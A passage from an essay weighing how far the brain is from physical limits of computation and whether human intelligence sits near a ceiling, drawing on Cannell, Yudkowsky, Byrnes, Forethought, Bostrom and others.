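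But the rule did little harm to the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review of the report, attributes its late date mainly to algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the expected 30 per cent. Cotra's assumptions implied that the effective computation available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the computation needed would therefore shift the date by about two years at the expected rate, and by only one at the actual rate.

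## How far the brain is from the physical limits of computing

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). This comes to 15 to 20 watts. Forecasters' estimates of how much less energy the same computing could take range from hardly any less to nearly a hundred billion times less.

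In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along their fibres as ions flow through the membrane. Yudkowsky argued that this wastes energy because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of fibre before it can fire again. He contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, a much more efficient enzyme.

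In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) concluded instead that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, Cannell reasoned, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines matched the brain, and AI researchers might compress those decades into a much shorter time. If the brain is near the limit, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement in catching up with it.

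### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

As in the dispute over cells, Cannell starts from the claim that reliable bits take more energy than the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV; 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Thermal motion flips a stored bit with probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At 0.1 eV this happens about once in 40 tries, and at 1 eV almost never, so Cannell uses 0.1 to 1 eV as the energy a bit requires in practice.

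Cannell treats a wire or nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile uses this energy again to copy the bit from its neighbour. Sending a bit one millimetre therefore takes at least 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is also about what real chips use. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibres, each carrying about 10 bits a second on average, so its wiring needs at least about 1 watt.

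Synapses, the junctions between neurons, do the computing. Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which scales each incoming signal by a stored strength. It does this by letting ions through, and chance variation in their number limits its precision. By Cannell's formula, the precision in bits is about half of log₂ N, where N is the number of ions. A precision of 8 bits takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 ions, which use about 6,000 eV at a little under 0.1 eV each. Cannell's best evidence is that a typical signal lets about 65,000 ions into the receiving cell.

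The brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt to perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. With the wiring included, the minimum is 1 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell takes as the brain's power budget.

Cannell thinks heat keeps the brain from being much smaller. An uncooled brain giving off 10 watts through 0.01 square metres of surface would settle at about 90 degrees Celsius, and one a tenth as wide would be hot enough to glow. But a ball with the brain's volume has about five times that surface, and blood carries off most of the heat. By the figures in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016), 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood a minute remove 20 watts, which warms the blood by less than half a degree. If a litre of water a minute entered a machine at 1 degree and left at 37, it would remove about 2,500 watts.

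Cannell's last step is to explain why the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Chips are about a million times faster in both respects. But every operation takes energy, so a brain-like computer that used 10 watts at the brain's speed would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. Cannell argues that, with a fixed amount of power, a huge, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one, because a learner has to store what it has experienced.

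### One synaptic operation, several minimums

The two sides disagree about the minimum energy a synaptic operation could take. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain uses 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Cannell puts the minimum at 6,000 eV, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so by that estimate the brain uses 10 to 100 times the minimum.

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objected that no law of physics requires the multiplication to be analog. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits. At the Landauer limit this costs

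2 × 8 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV,

or 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The brain uses about 200,000 to 2 million times as much, a range that includes Yudkowsky's half a million.

DaemonicSigil also rejected the higher price for reliable bits, because a machine can in principle recover all of that energy except the Landauer minimum.

Both minimums depend on further assumptions. Each extra bit of analog precision takes four times as many ions. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because AI systems need 5 to 8 bits to learn well, but the synapse measurements Cannell cites suggest about 5, which would take only about 1,000 ions. Cannell responds that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones use most of the energy. DaemonicSigil's figure of 0.32 eV is optimistically low. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has about 300 logic gates, most of which erase information, so a machine could approach 0.32 eV only if its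 inner steps were reversible.

| Multiplier | Minimum energy | The brain's use as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Analog, 8 bits (Cannell) | about 6,000 eV | 10 to 100 |
| Analog, 5 bits | about 100 eV | 600 to 6,000 |
| Digital, 300 gates that each erase one bit | about 6 eV | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Digital, erasing only the two inputs (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 eV | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Fully reversible | no fixed minimum | no fixed multiple |

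Cannell would reject the third row because it leaves out the wires between the gates. Cannell estimates that, with the wires included, a digital multiplier uses about as much energy as an analog one at 8 bits. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether wires have to lose energy.

### The prize contest

Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, offered money to anyone who seriously examined the physics. In the discussion, Yudkowsky asked how the brain could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit when each signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell has to pump back. Cannell replied that besides passing on a single bit, a synapse stores a strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it during learning. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain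 the 10,000-fold redundancy. Cannell's formula does explain it for an analog device, which becomes precise only by averaging over many particles, but it doesn't show why a computer has to be analog.

DaemonicSigil argued that sending a bit along a wire has no minimum energy requirement, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already acknowledged that light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss, but considered optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future.

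Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argued that even ordinary wires have no such limit. When the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises, the whole wire rises with it almost at once, so there are no tiles copying bits from one another. Chips lose energy because they charge and discharge their wires, and the loss grows with the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 0.5 volts to switch reliably, whereas 0.0007 volts would stand out clearly from the noise on a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both and therefore lose about

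(0.5 / 0.0007)² ≈ 500,000

times as much energy in their wires as they need to. Byrnes described several possible remedies, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, but doubted that chipmakers would adopt them soon.

A commenter called spxtr checked Cannell's limit against a real cable. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of it, 94 milliwatts arrive and the rest becomes heat. The cable could carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound of 10. The cable is about an inch thick, too thick to wire a chip or a brain, but its low loss shows that Cannell's bound is not a law of physics.

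*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports that the contest on Cannell's view of brain efficiency drew over 100 detailed comments. DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested checking a cable, won prizes for new technical arguments, which could support either side. But Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and judged the tile model "likely invalid".

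In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's essay, Cannell conceded that the claim should specify the limits of "conventional computation", which excludes reversible and quantum computers. Cannell thought the narrower claim was still enough to answer Yudkowsky, whose scenario has an AI improving itself rapidly on ordinary chips. Critics pointed out that an AI could become more capable by rewriting its software, without making any chip more energy-efficient. The narrower claim also leaves step 3 of the argument from nature intact, because a better search might find unconventional hardware.

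### Where the brain's energy goes

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated that in rodents, spikes take 47 per cent of the energy used for signalling. The currents that arriving signals cause in the receiving cells take another 34 per cent, and keeping cells at their resting voltage takes 13 per cent. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that changing synapses during learning takes 4 to 11 per cent as much energy as sending signals across them.

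By the figures that Sandberg cites, the human brain uses 38 per cent of its energy to maintain neurons' resting voltages and only 13 per cent to produce spikes. If neurons fired more than about three times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the energy used by one spike as 23 × 10⁻¹² joules, enough to erase almost 8 billion bits at the Landauer limit. A spike reaches about 8,000 synapses, so this is about a million bits per synapse. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) finds that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP a second. If it handles a signal every two seconds, as Cannell assumes, each signal uses about 3 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which agrees with the range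 in the worked example.

Most of the energy for signalling goes to communication. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that the human cortex uses about 3.5 watts to communicate and only 0.1 watts to compute. Cannell's minimum for the synapses of the whole brain is 0.1 to 1 watt, at least as much as Levy and Calvert's figure for computing, which suggests that real synapses work with less than 8 bits of precision.

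These measurements show how much power the brain uses, but not how many bits it has to erase. As Sandberg points out, the estimated distance from the physical limit depends largely on the number of operations assumed. In one model he considered, each spike erases about one bit. The brain then erases 10¹¹ bits a second, which needs 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, almost 11 orders of magnitude less than it uses. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), by contrast, puts the brain's energy use at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. It assumes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, each of which erases 128 bits, the size of two high-precision numbers in a computer, but neurons are far too noisy for such precision.

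### Chips in 2026

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the brain's capabilities would need over 10 terawatts. He expected engineers to take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency.

By one measure, AI chips already match the brain's energy efficiency. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip of the 2026 generation, performs up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers and draws roughly 2 kilowatts. Each operation therefore uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is within the brain's range for a synaptic operation. In 2022, Cannell estimated that the brain was about 30 times more energy-efficient than graphics chips. Part of the improvement since then comes from using less precise numbers, as Cannell expected.

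A chip could match the brain on this measure without matching it at thinking. A commenter on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objected that chip operations and "synaptic ops" are not comparable quantities. Chip operations are an exact engineering measure, but nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it would take to replace one synapse. Cannell guesses between one and ten.

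Chips also use more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper, gives 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much for fetching them from memory. At that rate, fetching one 4-bit number takes about 800 to 8,000 times as much energy as a synaptic operation. A synapse avoids fetching because it stores its strength where it uses it. Chips reduce the energy per task by fetching each number once and using it for many tasks at the same time.

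Memory is the brain's other advantage. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or 2.3 × 10¹² bits, so matching the brain would take about 430 chips, which would draw almost a megawatt. The chips would have to run thousands of minds at once to bring the power per mind down towards the brain's.

### Larger and faster than a skull

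A computer can have its own building and power station because it doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on food, as a brain does. In the prize discussion, Byrnes pointed out that a machine as capable as a person would be cheap to run even if it used a thousand times as much power as a brain. That would be about 20 kilowatts, which costs 2 dollars an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage in rich countries. Byrnes added that an AI that mastered biology could grow brains in vats, much larger than human ones and cooled with cold liquid. Such brains would exceed human brains without being more energy-efficient.

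Higher speeds are also easier to reach in a machine that doesn't have to fit inside a skull. By Cannell's figure, a brain-like computer running a million times faster than a person would draw 10 megawatts, a small part of what a large AI data centre draws. The machine would have to be spread out to stay cool, so its signals would have farther to travel. But at half the speed of light, a signal crosses a hall 100 metres wide in 0.7 microseconds, while the brain's fastest signals take about a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres. Signal delays would therefore still allow the machine to run more than a thousand times faster than a brain.

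Yudkowsky argues that a fast machine performing a thousand steps in a row can imitate a thousand slow processors working side by side, but that the slow processors can't always imitate the machine, because some steps need the result of the one before. A rule of thumb in neuroscience is that a moment of perception takes the brain at most about 100 steps in a row. Cannell instead concludes from this limit that the brain has already found nearly the shortest way to perform such tasks.

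The brain's method may also be far from the most efficient. A person might take an hour to sort a thousand items, which a computer does in microseconds. Sandberg explains that the person has to represent each item through the activity of a great many neurons, while the computer works on the list directly. Even a computer that imitates neurons can do so with far fewer operations by using a simpler model. One detailed model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations for each millisecond of activity, and a simpler one that behaves similarly takes 13. Sandberg concludes that we can't use the brain's energy consumption to set a minimum for AI until people understand how intelligence works.

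Energy still matters for how many such machines there can be. Cannell calculated that running 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each would take 5 terawatts, more than all the electricity the world generates. Energy efficiency also matters for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* (2025), from the think tank Forethought, tries to add up every kind of improvement in AI. It measures them in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

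Software contributes the most, about 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and it assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, with 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6 would, which accounts for five of the 12 orders. Forethought expects another 4 to 10 orders from better data and better algorithms than the brain's, and the total uses the midpoint, seven.

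None of these numbers follows from a physical law. If a model can match a person after 10²⁶ operations, the first part shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. The total is also hard to believe if taken literally. Training 12 orders of magnitude more efficient would produce the equivalent of Forethought's GPT-6 with 10¹⁷ operations, which a single Rubin chip could perform in two seconds. Some of the gain may be possible only for much larger systems.

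For chips, Forethought uses the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erased bits per joule. At 10 erased bits per operation, this permits

3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule,

about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ that good chips managed in 2025. Only about two of those orders are available with present kinds of chip, roughly what Cannell expects too. The others require machines that run close to the Landauer limit, lose almost nothing in their wires and erase only 10 bits per operation. With the 300 gates of an ordinary multiplier, the total would fall to about five.

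Chip production could grow by another five orders of magnitude on Earth. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power could then multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. If that multiple applies to all the energy people now use, about 20 terawatts, the new supply would be 60,000 terawatts, well over half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Ordinary solar panels, at 22 per cent efficiency, couldn't supply that much even if they covered the whole planet.

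The three add up to 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 if machines in space collected all of the sun's output. An error of several orders of magnitude in any of the three would carry over into the total, so the total is much less certain than the claim that some room remains. Forethought's total also measures effective compute rather than ability, so it doesn't show how much more a system could do with ten times as much compute.

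### Reversible computing and the ultimate limits

Reversible computing could lose less energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Ordinary chips connect their wires abruptly to a fixed voltage, which turns most of the energy into heat. If the voltage rises gradually instead, the loss is inversely proportional to the time the rise takes. Two circuits at half speed can then do the work of one at full speed with half the heat, so saving energy this way requires more hardware.

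Cannell objects that a reversible computer has to store leftover results, lets errors build up, and is sensitive to noise. A machine that rarely makes errors has to erase few bits to correct them, so errors do not rule out reversible computing. But few people have worked on the technology. In 2023 Cannell described the field as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some students. Frank later joined Vaire Computing, a startup that reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy its circuits used. Nobody yet sells a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones.

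Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even reversible computers. A system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinguishable states a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and found a maximum of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is about 35 orders of magnitude more than Cannell's upper figure for the brain. But such a computer would be a ball of plasma at about a billion degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control one.

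## Whether human intelligence is near a ceiling

Physics allows far more computation than a brain performs, but more computation might not bring much more intelligence. Human minds may already be nearly as capable as any mind can be. In a 2017 *Wired* article, Kevin Kelly asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" A blog post replying to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, points out that he gave no positive evidence for a limit at the human level either. Until recently, most of the evidence on both sides came from how human brains evolved.

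### How the human brain grew

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, according to the University of Washington (2025). At 25 years a generation, that is about 240,000 generations. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, so only about 300 such mutations could have spread one after another. Many can spread at once, but a complicated new organ needs changes that build on earlier ones.

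The earliest members of the human line had brains of about 350 millilitres. Average brain size peaked at 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. *Messing with the mind* puts today's average at about 1,350 millilitres and notes that bodies grew over the same period as brains.

Researchers disagree about how steadily hominin brains grew. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) found two periods of growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change in between. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size and for how the species were related, and found that brains grew gradually within each species and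 faster in later species. Growth does not slow in either account as brains approach their modern size.

Volume is only a rough guide to ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall human species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 millilitres. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel therefore counts neurons instead. Her method dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, so counting the nuclei in a few drops gives the total. The monkey figures below come from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, the ape and human figures from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the elephant figures from Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), *The elephant brain in numbers*.

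| Species | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) |
|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.3 |
| Macaque | 6.4 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 |
| Gorilla | 33 |
| Human | 86 |
| African elephant | 257 |

The elephant has about 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, has only about a third as many neurons as a person's.

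*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of any primate brain with that many neurons. The paper suggests that other apes can't get enough energy to support more neurons and that human ancestors overcame this limit. Herculano-Houzel attributes this to cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and easier to digest. If that is right, the food supply determined the size of the human brain, and a primate brain could have evolved to be even larger with more food.

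### What Yudkowsky inferred from brain growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to infer from this history whether the gains from better thinking were running out. In a species near evolutionary balance, a little extra energy should help about as much in the brain as in the immune system, because selection would otherwise move energy from one to the other. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Brains instead grew about fourfold, so Yudkowsky concluded that the returns to thinking and to brain size did not fall sharply.

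This rules out less than it may seem to. Let x be the energy that the brain uses and a the amount of thinking it does per unit of energy, so that it does ax in total. If the benefit grows as the square root of ax, doubling a doubles the brain size that pays best. If the benefit grows as the logarithm, so that every doubling of thinking adds the same amount, then

ln(ax) = ln a + ln x.

If the benefit of thinking grows logarithmically, a better algorithm adds the same benefit at every brain size, so the best size stays the same. Brain growth driven by better algorithms therefore implies returns better than logarithmic, but they could still be diminishing. For example, if the benefit grows as the square root of the amount of thinking, four times as much thinking brings only twice the benefit.

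Easier access to calories would also make a larger brain worthwhile, even with logarithmic returns and no change in algorithms, so any brain growth that came from cooking is not evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion. The benefit of a larger brain is also measured in offspring rather than understanding. Yudkowsky acknowledges that competition for mates could greatly reward being slightly cleverer than a rival. He adds that the returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now.

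Yudkowsky's second argument is that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than the step from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the dates he uses, the later step took 1.8 million years and the earlier one took 3.2 million. Selection on brains may have become stronger, which would hide a growing difficulty. Yudkowsky replies that this could hide only a limited increase, because brains would have nearly stopped evolving if each mutation's advantage had become very small.

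Yudkowsky also argues that if returns were falling, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as many species have evolved poisons of similar strength. But Neanderthals came close, and they died out after modern humans reached their territory. The absence of close rivals today is therefore weak evidence against falling returns.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and people to better algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. Cannell attributes most of the difference to scale, estimating in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a brain three times larger and a childhood three times longer gave people about ten times as much learning as other primates, which was enough for language. Neither explanation implies a ceiling, because machines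 could have better algorithms than people or use more computation to learn.

### Whether people are near the bottom of the range

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Brains evolve over hundreds of thousands of years, but farming, writing and science all appeared within about the last 12,000. A species that slowly becomes more intelligent should therefore start a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, before evolution can make it much cleverer.

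"Soon" is a loose term here, because *Homo sapiens* existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone farmed. The argument also doesn't show how far the maximum possible intelligence is above the minimum needed for civilisation, so humans could be close to both.

Miles (2024), who writes on evolution, argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that evolution can't go much beyond the human level, because natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence once language and culture allowed thousands of strangers to cooperate. The premise that selection has stopped is doubtful. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants linked to long schooling had slightly fewer children, so selection still acts on these variants, though it doesn't favour them. But even if Miles is right, the limit applies only to natural selection. If natural selection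 stopped improving brains as soon as culture began, people would be about where Bostrom puts them, and engineers could continue from there.

### Limits that apply to brains but not to machines

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky considers this enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the usual size, but not why heads aren't slightly larger, since many mothers safely give birth to babies with large heads. Energy is another limit. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. Humans have 58 billion more neurons than chimpanzees, so the extra neurons use about 350 kilocalories a day, a seventh of a 2,500-kilocalorie diet.

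Making neurons smaller and packing them more tightly would shorten the distances between them, but *There are no free lunches* notes that human neurons are already near the size at which ion channels opening at random set off false signals. Larger brains need longer connections, which use more energy and add delays because nerve signals are slow. A computer can have more space, more power and much faster signals.

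People also take about two decades to grow up, and each generation has to learn everything again. Developers can train a machine once and make as many copies as they have hardware for. People share what they know mainly through language. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, according to a 2019 estimate by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, while an ordinary data-centre link carries billions of times as much.

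### Differences between people

Human ability can vary a lot without a new kind of brain. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was not much larger than average. Brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that link.

Genes account for much of the variation in intelligence, through thousands of variants with tiny effects. Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared about 270,000 people in 2018 and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence test scores. A prediction based on all their results explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in scores between people.

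In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu used this pattern to estimate how much better the best combination of existing variants could be. Suppose that 10,000 variants matter equally and that everyone has an even chance of getting the better version of each. The average person then has 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average (5,000/50). Among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the highest by chance would be only about seven standard deviations above it.

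The figure of 100 is not a forecast, because small genetic effects that add up near the average may not add up far from it. IQ also compares people with one another, so it has no clear meaning that far outside the human range. Animal breeding suggests that large gains are possible but come with health problems. At eight weeks, chickens of a 2005 meat breed weighed over four times as much as those of a breed kept unchanged since 1957, but heavy breeds often have leg and heart problems.

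Bostrom and Sandberg would ask why natural selection hasn't already made the better variants common. Many of these variants may have effects too small for selection to favour in a species with a small effective population. New harmful mutations also keep appearing. Both explanations imply real room for improvement, but a third would not, which is that some of the variants raise test scores but reduce health or fertility.

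### Evolution did not select for science

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano objected to using the step from chimpanzees to people as a guide to AI progress. Chimpanzees gain little from designing technology or accumulating knowledge, so evolution had barely selected for those abilities. Once the abilities became useful, small changes to the brain could produce enormous gains. AI developers try to make useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects AI to progress more steadily, without a comparable jump.

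This objection weakens predictions of a sudden jump but strengthens the case that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. If selection never favored scientific ability, people are unlikely to be close to the best possible scientists. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that natural selection often works against intelligence. A cleverer brain uses more energy and matures more slowly, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acts on unrelated problems, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites.

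In the Wason selection task, a reasoning test that Yudkowsky mentions, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that about three-quarters of their subjects succeeded when the rule was about who may drink beer. Both versions have the same logic, so the logic alone can't explain why the letter and number version is harder. One explanation is that human reasoning evolved largely for social life.

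Chess gives a measure of the brain's inefficiency. Yudkowsky notes that the program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than the world champion Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second. By Cannell's figures, a brain performs at least 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, over 30,000 times as many. The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, and humans did not evolve to play chess, but this second limitation also applies to physics.

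### How much of human success is culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. The Yandruwandha had developed that method over generations, and no one person had worked out all of it.

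Henrich also cites an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from others. Two-year-olds are still developing, so this doesn't show that adults reason no better than chimpanzees.

If culture produced most of the gain in human capability, a better brain might not produce another gain like it. As Yudkowsky presents this objection, the ability to accumulate knowledge could be a threshold that a species crosses only once, and going from no accumulation to a little could matter more than going from a little to a lot. He replies that people may have barely crossed this threshold, since the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, and people still can't transfer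 a complete skill to one another as computers can.

Henrich's evidence does raise the standard a machine has to meet. Nuclear power and vaccines are achievements of civilisation, so a machine that surpassed every individual might still be less capable than people working together. But people combine their abilities poorly. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Yudkowsky adds that scientists spend years in school, sleep for a third of the day and duplicate one another's work. AI systems trained on human writing also start with much of the culture that Henrich describes.

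### Whether intelligence is one thing

Kelly argued that intelligence is many separate abilities, and that no mind can be best at all of them because improving one means giving up some of another. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem shows that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

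The no-free-lunch theorem is correct, but nearly all of the possible problems it averages over have no pattern. One mind can do worse than another on those problems and better on every problem anyone meets in the real world. The theorem applies to both people and mice, yet people are better than mice at almost every kind of planning.

*There are no free lunches* accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that they do not yet limit human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which would be surprising if strength in one ability usually meant weakness in another. Brains also devote much of their capacity to keeping a body alive and managing relationships, tasks a machine could drop. Where two styles of thinking do conflict, a machine could switch between them. Hoel suggested that narrow systems would always outperform a general one, but a machine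 could contain many narrow systems and choose the right one for each task.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its setting, so a cleverer brain alone would change little. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Most people with very high IQs never solve a major problem, and those who succeed also need the right education, tools and moment in history.

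Chollet is right that a mind needs opportunities to use its ability, and this affects how fast a machine could achieve anything in the physical world. It doesn't imply a ceiling at the human level, because developers can give a machine a library, a laboratory or a thousand colleagues. Human brains also work far outside the setting they evolved in. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that brains that evolved to make bows and arrows can program computers.

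### What observers can learn from their own existence

Some philosophers and engineers have argued that intelligence can't be very hard to produce, since blind evolution produced it. Shulman and Bostrom point out a flaw in this argument. Even if intelligent life arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to ask how hard it is to produce would live on a planet where it arose. So the fact that intelligence evolved here may be no evidence that it is easy to produce.

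Whether it is evidence depends on a dispute in probability theory. Suppose that ten people exist if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but would have a 1 per cent chance after tails, so the odds are 100 to 1 for heads. Under the self-indication assumption, you also count your existence as evidence for tails, by 100 to 1, because 100 times as many people exist in that case. The two effects cancel, leaving even odds.

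The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion while looking at almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved gives no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so one has to look at the details of how it happened.

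The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. Humans could have existed even if these animals had not evolved such abilities, so the abilities are fair evidence that evolution can get that far without extraordinary luck. They don't show how much luck was needed for the steps before the common ancestor, or for the last step to human ability, which no other living species has taken.

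Timing gives some information about that last step. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that human evolution required a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they fall at random moments, however hard each one was. Observers appear soon after the last, so one hard step could easily be recent. A second would be a coincidence. With five hard steps in 4 billion years, the chance that any of the other four also falls in the last 6 million is about

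4 × 6/4,000 = 0.6 per cent.

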